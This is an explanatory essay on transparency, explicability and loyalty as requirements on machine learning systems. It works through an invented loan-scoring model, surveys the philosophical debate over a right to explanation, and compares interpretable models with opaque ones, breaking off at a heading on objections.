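# Transparency, explicability and loyalty as requirements on machine learning systems

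## What the principles ask and why learning systems make them hard to meet

Ethicists, regulators and standards bodies require transparency, explicability and loyalty of machine learning systems, which are computer programs whose behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Transparency means giving people with a claim to it information about a system, its use and its makers. Explicability means that someone can say how the system works and who answers for it. Loyalty means putting the user's interests ahead of those of the system's provider (the organisation that built it), deployer (the organisation that put it to use) or sponsors, and disclosing conflicts between them. Loyalty is less commonly required, and its name is unsettled. CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence*, the French data protection authority's English summary of a 2017 report, lists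 loyalty as one of two founding principles and then describes it as "fairness".

### From written rules to learned weights

A bank that writes its lending rule by hand might refuse anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income. An employee chose that limit and can defend it or admit it was a guess.

To build a learning system, the lender first gathers records of its past loans, called the training data. Each row contains a description of a borrower and whether that borrower repaid. The quantities that describe the borrower, such as income or debt, are called features. A training procedure then looks for the weights that make the predictions fit the records as closely as possible. Each weight is a number that sets how far a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

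The search for weights uses a penalty for each past borrower. In logistic regression, a common and simple kind of model, this penalty is −ln(p), where p is the model's probability for what really happened. For a borrower who repaid, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model estimated a 90% chance of repayment and about 1.05 if it estimated 35%. The procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the total penalty over all past borrowers stops falling.

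People still make important choices when they select the records and features and set the decision threshold, the score at which a refusal becomes an approval. But nobody picks the weights, so no employee can say what a given weight was meant to achieve.

### An invented loan decision

Take an invented lender, whose figures come from no real bank. Its model has three features and computes a score z, with money in thousands of euros:

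z = −2.0 + 0.06 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in job

The lender approves a loan when z is zero or more. An applicant earns 40, owes 12 and has spent one year in the job.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Amount added to z |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | fixed | −2.0 |
| Income | 0.06 × 40 | +2.4 |
| Debt | −0.10 × 12 | −1.2 |
| Years in job | 0.20 × 1 | +0.2 |
| Score | | −0.6 |

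The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any score z into a probability of repayment between 0 and 1. It gives 50% at z = 0, so the lender's threshold means that it lends only if repayment is at least as likely as default. Here p = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 1 / 2.82, or about 35%, so the lender refuses the loan.

Anyone with a calculator can check that refusal, but the formula doesn't explain why a year in a job should be worth 0.20. The only available answer is that 0.20 fitted the past borrowers, so the next question is which loans the records cover, which years they come from, and whom the lender had already turned away. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a technical specification from a European standards body, states that whoever deploys a system should be able to answer why they selected a particular data source.

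The applicant is the decision subject, the person the lender makes a decision about. The user is the loan officer who reads the score. The lender is the deployer, and if it bought the model from a software firm, that firm is the provider. Many guidelines loosely use "users" to refer to applicants, even though loan officers and applicants need quite different information.

Real models may have thousands of inputs and no readable formula of this kind. A neural network, for instance, passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to the results between layers, so the effect of an extra thousand euros of debt can depend on every other input. All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but there is far too much of it for a person to follow.

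### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

A system is opaque to someone who cannot see or cannot follow its workings. In the 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, which call for different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest of them. The lender could publish its formula but chooses not to, perhaps to keep it from competitors or to prevent applicants from gaming it. Disclosing the formula solves this problem, at least for whoever receives it.

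Disclosing a formula does not make it understandable to people who lack the technical skill to read it. An applicant who has never seen an exponential function gains little from the printed formula, although a clerk could explain it in ten minutes. The remedy is to explain the formula in plain language or to provide an adviser who can read it for the applicant.

Complexity makes learning systems opaque even to experts. Burrell's example was a spam filter that weighs individual words. A list of the words with the largest weights does not resemble a reason that a person would give for calling a message a scam. Organisations have two main responses to this kind of opacity. They can use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, or they can keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces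 afterwards.

A lender can therefore remove one source of opacity without removing the others. Publishing the weights of a large neural network ends the secrecy but leaves the applicant no better informed.

### Where the principles came from

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six of the many lists of principles for artificial intelligence already published: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, the engineering association IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a statement from the European Commission's ethics advisers, five principles from a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups. Most of the 47 principles in these lists fitted under the four that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves)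 and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly).

Another recurring demand in the documents, that people be able to understand automated decisions and hold someone to account for them, did not fit any of the four principles. The documents had no common word for it. Asilomar used "transparency", the Commission's advisers "accountability", IEEE both, the House of Lords committee "intelligibility", and the Partnership "understandable and interpretable". Floridi and colleagues, who find the idea in all six documents but give no wording for Montreal, named it explicability. It combines intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

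They argue for adding explicability because the other four principles depend on it. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does. A person who hands a decision to a machine exercises autonomy only if they know how the machine would act in their place. Justice requires holding people and organisations to account for a bad outcome, which requires some understanding of why it happened. The refused applicant's complaint of unfair treatment, for example, will fail if no one can reconstruct how the refusal came about. This argument makes explicability look like a means to the other four principles, and philosophers dispute whether it is a principle in its own right.

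The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted all five principles in its draft guidelines of December 2018, with "Operate transparently" as the motto for explicability. Floridi also sat on that group, so its agreement with AI4People is not independent confirmation. The draft defined technological transparency as the ability of people at different levels of expertise to audit and comprehend a system. It added business model transparency, meaning that people know what the developers and deployers intend with the system. An applicant might understand the loan formula and still not know that the lender set the approval threshold so that it could sell a more expensive product to the people it refused.

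The draft drew more than 500 comments. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), dropped beneficence. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the remaining principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The guidelines also set out seven more concrete requirements, which put the two halves of explicability under separate headings. Transparency covers traceable data and processes, explanations adapted to the person receiving them, and notice that one is dealing with an AI system. Accountability covers auditing and redress. The guidelines are voluntary, and binding duties come from legislation.

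The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own principles in 2019. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who build and run AI systems should provide information that:

- gives people a general understanding of the systems, including their limitations;
- makes people aware when they are interacting with one;
- sets out, "where feasible and useful", the data, factors or logic behind an output in plain terms;
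- enables those whom an output harms to challenge it.

The qualifier in the third item gives a deployer real room to argue that an explanation is not feasible. The OECD acknowledges that requiring explanations can lower a system's accuracy, since the designer may have to reduce the variables to a number that humans can handle. It can also put privacy or security at risk and burden small firms more than large ones. The OECD suggests a choice of explanations instead of a single standard. A deployer could give the main factors in a decision, the decisive ones, the data or logic behind the result, or the reason a similar-looking case came out differently. The refused applicant may care most about the last of these if a colleague on the same salary got the loan.

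The standards are fairly accommodating of secrecy. The OECD's transparency principle does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, partly because these may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. ETSI also leaves intellectual property protections unchanged. Floridi and colleagues went further for court disputes, recommending procedures for disclosing commercially sensitive information and, where disclosure would be too dangerous, technical substitutes such as zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

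Versions of the transparency principle also appear in lists from Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, and in a Chinese industry convention, according to a table of national documents compiled by Long and colleagues. There is less agreement on what transparency means.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

The example of the invented lender shows how the terms differ. The lender is *transparent* when it tells applicants that a model scores them, who built the model and which past loans it was trained on. It could disclose all of this even if the model were a neural network that nobody can understand, which is why Long and colleagues observe that a system can be transparent without being interpretable.

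*Interpretability* belongs to the model. The three-feature formula has it, and would still have it if the lender locked the formula in a safe.

An *explanation* is an account of a particular result for a particular person. For example, the lender might write to the applicant that the debt of €12,000 took 1.2 off the score. The lender can copy this statement from the calculation if the model is interpretable, but has to rely on a post-hoc method if the model is opaque, and the explanation may then not match what produced the refusal. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it matches what produced the result.

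*Explicability* also requires that someone be responsible for the system. The lender meets it if it can explain the refusal and name the manager who answers for the model and can have an error corrected.

Official documents depart from this usage, and the differences matter to anyone who signs a contract or conducts an audit. In *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework that the US standards institute NIST published in January 2023, transparency can answer the question "what happened", explainability "how", and interpretability "why". Interpretability in this sense concerns what an output means to the person using it, so a vendor could supply it for a model of any complexity. ETSI treats explicability and explainability as synonyms meaning "show your working", though its documentation rules also provide for identifying the liable party. It also warns that in an older computer science usage,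 a "transparent" process is one that runs without the user noticing, which is almost the opposite of what the ethicists want.

Researchers also disagree about what transparency covers. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science, includes both knowing why a model performed as it did and being able to justify how people designed the system and what it decided. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, scholars of public governance and European law, argue that constant talk of explaining black boxes has changed what transparency means. Their concern has some merit, since a lender may send every applicant an explanation without disclosing where its data came from or why it uses a model at all.

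A system can also have any of these properties without being good. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that these qualities are hard to check in an opaque one. The invented formula might be fully readable and still penalise people who change jobs to care for a relative.

### The questions in order

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, separates information about how an organisation governs its system from information about what happened in one case. It also separates the reasons for a decision from the matter of who is responsible and whom to contact for a human review. Someone responsible for the lender's model has to deal with all of these, roughly in this order:

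1. Does the lender owe an explanation, and to whom: the applicant, the loan officer, a regulator?
2. Will a readable model do the job, or is there a good enough reason to use an opaque one?
3. What should the provider and the deployer publish about the system before it decides any case?
4. Which inputs produced this refusal, and how much did each one count?
5. What could the applicant change to get a loan in future (recourse), and how can the applicant challenge this refusal as a mistake and have it reviewed (contestability)?
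6. If a language model took part, does the reasoning it wrote out match what produced its answer?
7. Do the people who receive the explanation understand more, or decide better, because of it?
8. Does the explanation satisfy the law?
9. Whose interests does the system serve when those of its user and its deployer diverge, and what test would reveal it?
10. Who answers for mistakes, and who outside the team checks?

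## Deciding whether an explanation is owed

US credit law obliges lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, and EU data protection law lets people contest solely automated decisions that seriously affect them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Many decisions fall outside such laws, and legislators have to decide what the law should require. Both problems depend on when a decision-maker morally owes an explanation to the person it decides about, which philosophers still dispute.

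### Speaking up for oneself

Much of the debate responds to Kate Vredenburgh, who grounds the right to explanation in an interest she calls informed self-advocacy (*The Right to Explanation*, 2022). It consists of the abilities to have a say in the rules one lives under, to adjust one's behaviour to meet them, and to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected.

1. People have a right against decision-makers when it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and costs nobody more than they could reasonably be asked to bear.
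2. Informed self-advocacy is a weighty interest wherever people cannot realistically avoid an institution with power over them. Such an institution is legitimate and fair only if those under it can follow its rules and correct its mistakes.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, because nobody can follow or dispute a rule they can only guess at.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information.
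5. Decision-makers can supply them at a tolerable cost.
6. Decision-makers in such institutions therefore owe explanations to the people they decide about.

The argument does not depend on computers. Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what crime he is accused of.

Step 4 needs defending, because people can sometimes contest a decision with less than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before, though nobody had complained about his behaviour at work since. The friend's report of the score was enough evidence for Behm's father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination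 complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although no employer ever explained the rejections.

Vredenburgh replies by imagining a Kyle whose father is not a lawyer. This Kyle hears "red" and has no idea what the test measures or whether it is relevant to the job. To see that something may be wrong, he needs the employer's reasons for thinking the score relevant. Similarly, an applicant who learns that they were rejected because of a poor credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

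I find this convincing as far as it goes, but the case also shows how much depended on the father's training.

If nobody had helped the other Kyle interpret an explanation, it might have been no more useful to him than the word "red" was. Vredenburgh accepts this point and adds free expert help to the right to an explanation. She also says the case does not show that employers owe explanations for most of their decisions.

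The right covers two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need to criticise the rule or its application. A causal explanation states what generally brings about the result the rule rewards, which people need to plan. The invented lender could give both without describing how the computer arrived at −0.6. For the normative explanation, it could tell applicants that it refuses anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is below 50%, and that it counts debt because past borrowers with large debts repaid less often. For the causal explanation, it could add what economists know about the habits and circumstances that help people repay.

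### Autonomy and public power

According to the argument from autonomy, people are entitled to direct their own lives and cannot do so without knowing what stands in their way, so whoever put an obstacle there should explain it. With an explanation, a refused mortgage applicant can learn what to change. Someone whose health insurer refuses a request because of a pre-existing condition cannot change the condition, but can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) sets out this case before raising doubts about the right.

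Respecting people's autonomy also means not expecting them to study the rules of every institution they deal with, since they have better uses for their time. This is one of Vredenburgh's reasons for providing experts.

Floridi and colleagues were concerned with the autonomy of the person who hands a decision to a machine, rather than that of the person the decision is about. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that explicability should serve both, protecting the autonomy of those who decide and giving those they decide about good grounds for trust.

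Governments have a further reason to explain themselves. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the people who authorise a power must be able to determine whether officials use it legitimately and with proper authority. Opaque systems can make that impossible, so those who govern with them must be able to explain them. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice of Lazar's paper, calls this a publicity requirement. Reuben Binns adds that the explanation must appeal to principles that citizens share, a condition that Huang and Grote (2026) cite with approval in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. For example, a tax office could not defend its choice of whom to audit by citing one religion's teaching about honest work.

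This argument applies more to whole systems than to single cases, and the people owed an explanation include citizens who never apply for anything. It applies less well to private lenders, since a bank does not govern its applicants as a tax office does. Vredenburgh's argument also covers private institutions that distribute goods people cannot reasonably do without.

### Duties that remain when an explanation is useless

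Suppose a refused loan applicant is about to emigrate, will never borrow again and has no wish to appeal. An explanation would not help this person advocate for themselves, but the lender may still have wronged them, for instance by never properly considering the application.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, which could account for this wrong. Some of these duties are epistemic, concerning what the decision-maker believes and on what grounds, and others are practical, concerning what it does. They argue that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties, and that this weighs heavily against using it. If they are right, a letter of explanation may come too late to help, because a lender that cannot tell why its model scores someone low may be unable to tell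 whether it has considered that person properly.

Samuel Dishaw defends a related right in *The Right to a Justification* (Political Philosophy, 2025). According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw holds that the justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. Dishaw therefore asks more of the lender than Vredenburgh does, since she would usually accept a general statement of the rule.

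### What institutions would have to supply

Taylor's doubts begin with what a useful explanation has to contain. It must name a factor that made a difference to the decision, at the right level of detail. A lender that cites a short loan history has named such a factor, but the applicant may wonder why loan history counts. Using it seems fair if a long history indicates responsible borrowing, but if a long history merely tends to accompany wealth, the lender is penalising people for not being rich. To know which is true, the applicant needs the lender's reason for using the factor.

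The reasons for an automated decision may be hard to find, because nobody knows whether complex models will reliably reveal which factors made the difference. A machine also has no motives, so Taylor compares asking for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you. Asking the institution instead would expose banks, hospitals and police forces to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, however it reached its decisions.

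In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one.

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation helps people speak up for themselves only if it is true and someone can check it independently. When decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go, instead of setting them in advance, meeting those conditions makes their decisions less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions as well as in AI systems. They would still require full explanations in some cases, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

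Even a true explanation may be of little use to the person who gets it. Grote and Paulo (2025), as discussed by Huang and Grote, argue that interpreting an explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which lay people often lack. They want independent institutions to establish that a system is safe, as in medicine. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people get the illusion of a remedy but nothing of substance. They would keep individual rights but put more effort into impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

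Vredenburgh answers much of this by arguing that the decision-maker owes only a high-level description of its rules, and that experts help people use it at no charge. Her best evidence that a general description can be enough comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to send welfare debt notices. The algorithm assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits. Campaigners publicised the method, and people could then correct mistaken notices without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

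Indiana's pilot programme to automate welfare eligibility shows why people need experts who can explain decisions. Claimants received denials that cited a "failure to cooperate", but they no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. Experts cost money, and Munch and Bjerring (2025) ask in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* whether language models could make explanations cheaper.

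Taylor's point about reasons only partly applies to a lender. The lender's model has no motives, but employees had reasons for choosing loan history as an input and for setting the approval threshold. Taylor responds that companies usually keep such reasons secret. But a duty to explain would end that secrecy, so the secrecy can hardly count against the duty. Taylor's point about reasons does hold for the model's individual weights, which nobody chose.

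Checking outcomes is not enough either. Huang and Grote observe that critics who turn to societal effects or independent safety institutions leave out the individual's agency. Suppose a clerk at the invented lender had typed a debt of €1,200 as €12,000. With the correct figure, the applicant would score +0.48 and get the loan. An audit of overall refusal rates would probably miss the mistake, but the applicant would spot it on reading that a debt of €12,000 took 1.2 off the score. A right to inspect one's own data might also reveal it, but with thousands of inputs the applicant would not know where to look.

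### The decision or the machine

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that a harmful act calls for a justification, whoever performs it, and that the guidelines are therefore wrong to demand explicability of systems in general. He expects a reason from his daughter when she hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and nobody would conclude from this that children in general must be explicable. Similarly, refusing a loan needs a justification whether a clerk or a neural network does it, but a move in the board game Go does not.

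For decisions that do need justifying, Robbins sees a catch:

1. An explanation is useful only if a person can check that the considerations behind the decision were acceptable.
2. To check them, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows that can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
4. So wherever an explanation would be useful, machine learning is unnecessary.

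The lender should reject an explanation that cites the applicant's height and the neighbours' skin colour. If the explanation instead cites a low ratio of debt to savings, the lender could have programmed a rule using that ratio from the start.

Step 3 fails for the invented lender. Even if everyone agrees that income, debt and years in a job are the only acceptable considerations, the decision still depends on how they are weighted, and machine learning supplies the weights. The applicant scores −0.6 if each thousand euros of debt lowers the score by 0.10, but exactly zero, which is enough for a loan, if it lowers the score by 0.05. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones beforehand. Robbins is right about decisions whose whole rule is known in advance, such as whether a claimant has reached pension age, and nobody should train a model for those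 decisions.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also shift attention away from the process. They argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves aims such as fairness and trust better than transparency does. One of Robbins's examples counts against dropping the process altogether. An algorithm might correctly label a prisoner dangerous, but do so because of the prisoner's race. A judge should still reject that reason.

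### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex London, whose argument Taylor reports, points out that many clinical recommendations have strong evidence behind them but no good explanation. If doctors are right to rely on such treatments, they can also rely on a diagnostic model that has performed well in tests, and demanding an explanation for every automated clinical decision would be a mistake. Cheon agrees that accuracy can outweigh explicability in diagnosis, and treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless there are good reasons to override it.

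The comparison with medicine doesn't fit loans well. Unlike a doctor and patient, who normally want the same result, a lender and applicant may want different ones. An applicant also cannot reject a lender's refusal the way a patient can reject a treatment.

Even in medicine, the argument is only as good as the evidence that the model is reliable. Developers usually estimate a model's error rate on records they did not use to train it. If the model misjudges 120 of 1,000 past loans, the estimate is 12%. The margin for chance is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 10% and 14%. Huang and Grote give two conditions for trusting such an estimate. The test set must be large enough, and the cases the model is used on must follow the same distribution as the test records. The calculation does not involve the model's inner workings, which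 is why reliability can seem to make explanation unnecessary.

The second condition fails when the population changes. Suppose 800 of the test loans went to employees, with 80 errors (10%), and 200 went to self-employed people, with 40 errors (20%). If self-employed people later make up 60% of borrowers, the overall error rate rises from 12% to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%, even though the model is the same. Self-employed applicants had reason to worry even before the change, because the error rate for their group was already 20%.

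A lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. Its test records therefore cannot show how many refusals were mistaken, which is what a refused applicant wants to know.

A model can also be very good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use something measurable instead. Huang and Grote list several notorious cases, including one in which health costs stood in for health needs and another in which a school's past results helped to set its pupils' individual grades. A sick person who cannot get treatment costs little, so a model that predicted costs perfectly could still rank that person as healthy. Testing on further records would not reveal the problem, because those records contain the same badly chosen target.

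Anyone who offers reliability in place of an explanation should show that the system is built to predict what matters, that the test cases resemble the people it now judges, that the results hold for each relevant group, and that someone will keep checking. Huang and Grote put this burden on developers and decision-makers, since ordinary people cannot be expected to run the tests.

### One standard for people and machines

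Loan officers, too, may be unable to say exactly why they turned someone down. Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics hold algorithms to a double standard, and Huang and Grote cite them for the worry that such a standard would harm the design of institutions. For example, a bank might keep an erratic loan officer because a more consistent model would have to meet stricter rules. Karlan and Kugelberg likewise see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of similar matters in science policy. By contrast, Taylor reports that Günther and Kasirzadeh want automated systems to meet a higher standard of transparency than human beings.

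The dispute is easier to settle if one separates the reasons owed to a person from the checks an institution should carry out. Vredenburgh's right applies to human bureaucracies as much as to software, so a refused applicant has the same claim to a reason in either case. She adds that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because explanations are easier to produce from a program. Loan officers make different mistakes, while a single model repeats its mistake in every branch. That justifies more testing and documentation for the model, but it doesn't justify telling people less when a human refuses them.

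### A procedure applied to three cases

Vredenburgh proposes a test that begins with the stakes of a decision and then separates harms and entitlements from benefits. Taking the objections into account turns the test into five questions for a deployer.

1. How badly could the decision hurt the person, and could they easily avoid or ignore it? If little is at stake, the deployer owes no individual explanation.
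2. Does the decision impose a harm or withhold an entitlement? If so, people must have the opportunity to understand the rule. If it hands out a benefit for which people compete, a more abstract account may do, provided that it leaves the competitors equally well placed.
3. What would someone do with the explanation? A person who wants to correct a mistake needs different information from a doctor who is checking a diagnosis or a citizen who is judging a policy.
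4. Would evidence of reliability serve that purpose just as well?
5. If the deployer owes an explanation and cannot give a true one, how should it change the model or the model's role?

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends against systems that largely replace the decision-maker and leave people to check the outputs. Opaque systems can still support high-risk decisions in other roles, as long as someone can explain the decision itself.

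Being refused a loan can change the course of someone's life, and most people cannot avoid lenders. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement. She thinks applicants need more detail about their own case where poorer people depend on credit for their education, and less where banks have to use several scoring models. The applicant wants to correct mistakes and to plan, and an error rate helps with neither. The lender therefore owes the applicant its rule, the reasons for the rule, the facts that decided the case, and someone who can help interpret them. This is easy when the model uses only three features. If nobody can truthfully explain a neural network's refusals, the lender should stop using it to refuse people. Robbins would go further and allow only hand-written rules.

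Robbins discusses software that classifies a photograph of a mole as malignant or not. He sees no need for an explanation because the software outperforms dermatologists, who themselves find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, and because a positive result leads only to a biopsy. But he overlooks negative results, and the stakes there are high because a missed cancer can kill. Even so, the patient wants a correct diagnosis, and good evidence of reliability serves that purpose better than an account of which pixels mattered. The evidence has to cover patients like the one being examined, since, as Robbins notes, the software does poorly on dark skin. The clinic should know the rates of missed cancers and false alarms for each group of patients, and should not rely on the software where those rates are poor or unknown. If doctors began to treat people based on the software alone,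 without a biopsy, they would need an explanation they could check against their own knowledge.

**The film recommender.** The user is also the decision subject, as Cheon notes, and can ignore the suggestion. A bad suggestion wastes an evening, so the service owes no individual explanation. It may still owe something to the public. Taylor imagines a YouTube viewer who learns that the site picked a conspiracy video because it resembled earlier choices. The recommendation seems less harmless once one learns that the site picked the video because people who watch such videos are more likely to binge. Many such choices together harm society, so the company should give regulators and researchers evidence of what its system promotes and with what effect.

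## Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one

A lender that must give applicants its reasons can do so most easily with an interpretable model. Besides formulas like the hypothetical lender's, the main kinds are scorecards, short decision trees and additive models. Each becomes hard to read in a different way as it grows.

### Three kinds of readable model

A scorecard gives whole-number points for each fact about a person and adds them up. The invented lender could replace its formula with this one and lend at 2 points or more:

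| Fact | Points | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | under 30: 0; 30–49: 2; 50 or more: 4 | 2 |
| Debt (thousand euros) | under 5: 0; 5–14: −1; 15 or more: −3 | −1 |
| Years in job | under 2: 0; 2–5: 1; more than 5: 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 |

The applicant can check this refusal without a calculator. Scorecards look like something an expert wrote on the back of an envelope, but an algorithm can learn them from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Four items about past arrests and youth add a point each, and being 40 or older takes one off. A score of 1 means a 50% risk and a score of 2 means 73.1%. The algorithm chooses the points by minimising

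average logistic penalty + λ × number of items used,

where the penalty is the one that trained the lender's formula, and λ is the loss of fit that the designer will accept to get rid of one item. Rudin puts the limit of readability at about seven items, give or take two, because people cannot hold more in mind at once. Anyone can add up thirty items, but few people could see how they work together.

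A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next step. In this one, if the debt is above €10,000, the next question is whether the income is below €50,000, and if it is, the application is refused. The applicant answers yes to both. Unlike the scorecard, this tree can count debt against only those people with low incomes. But each further level can double the number of endpoints, so a tree with three levels has at most 8 and one with ten has at most 1,024.

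Even a short path through a decision tree can mislead. Suppose the tree first tests time in the job, but refuses everyone with more than €20,000 of debt whatever the result. A refused applicant who reads the path will think their time in the job counted against them. *No silver bullet* warns that paths in trees and rule lists can contain many such redundant conditions, and recommends computing an explanation from which nothing more can be removed.

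A generalised additive model is a sum of one curve per input:

z = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in job)

The lender's original formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. It adds 4.0 for 20 years in the job, which cancels out €40,000 of debt. A curve could instead rise by 0.2 a year for five years and then stay flat, so 20 years would add only 1.0. The applicant, with one year in the job, would still score −0.6. A person can follow the decision by reading one value off each graph and adding them.

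The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, also includes terms for selected pairs of inputs. With 37 inputs there are 666 possible pairs, and a person can read a model that uses many of them only one part at a time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) therefore classify trees as models a person can work through from start to finish, and additive models as models with parts a person can inspect separately.

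### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Researchers who trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die found that hospital records linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, it would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers could not tell what else of this kind the network had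 learned, so they decided not to use it on patients. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on pneumonia records and found the same pattern in its asthma term, where an expert could see it and remove it.

More testing on the hospitals' records would have confirmed the rule, since it was true of those records. Readability helped only because someone who understood pneumonia read the model. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another additive method, cautions that learned rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement, and warns against treating them as causes without checking them against knowledge of the field.

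Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested what editing a readable model can achieve. They trained ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. Their additive model found 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. Across repeated runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Editing those terms and giving men and women different starting values reduced the gap to about 1 point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women also reduced an opaque model's gap to about 1 point, but did not show where the gap came from, as editing did.

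### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not rest on opaque models with explanations attached.

1. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be a readable copy of it, and nobody would need the original. So a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere.
2. The people who receive explanations cannot tell which ones are wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a false account.
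3. Even where the outputs agree, the explanation may use different inputs from the model.
4. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so none of this applies to it.
5. With tabular data and meaningful features, it is usually about as accurate.
6. Organisations should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, illustrates step 3. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

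The recidivism model COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer inputs also reduces data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries (1 − 0.99^130) contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

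Step 1 is too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The statement "With €6,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a neural network, and the lender can check it by running the network again. The argument works best against methods that build a simpler approximation of the model, such as LIME. Rudin answers that statements like the one about debt still leave out too much. A judge who learns which change would have lowered a COMPAS score does not learn that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and so cannot tell how to take that seriousness into account.

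### Objections

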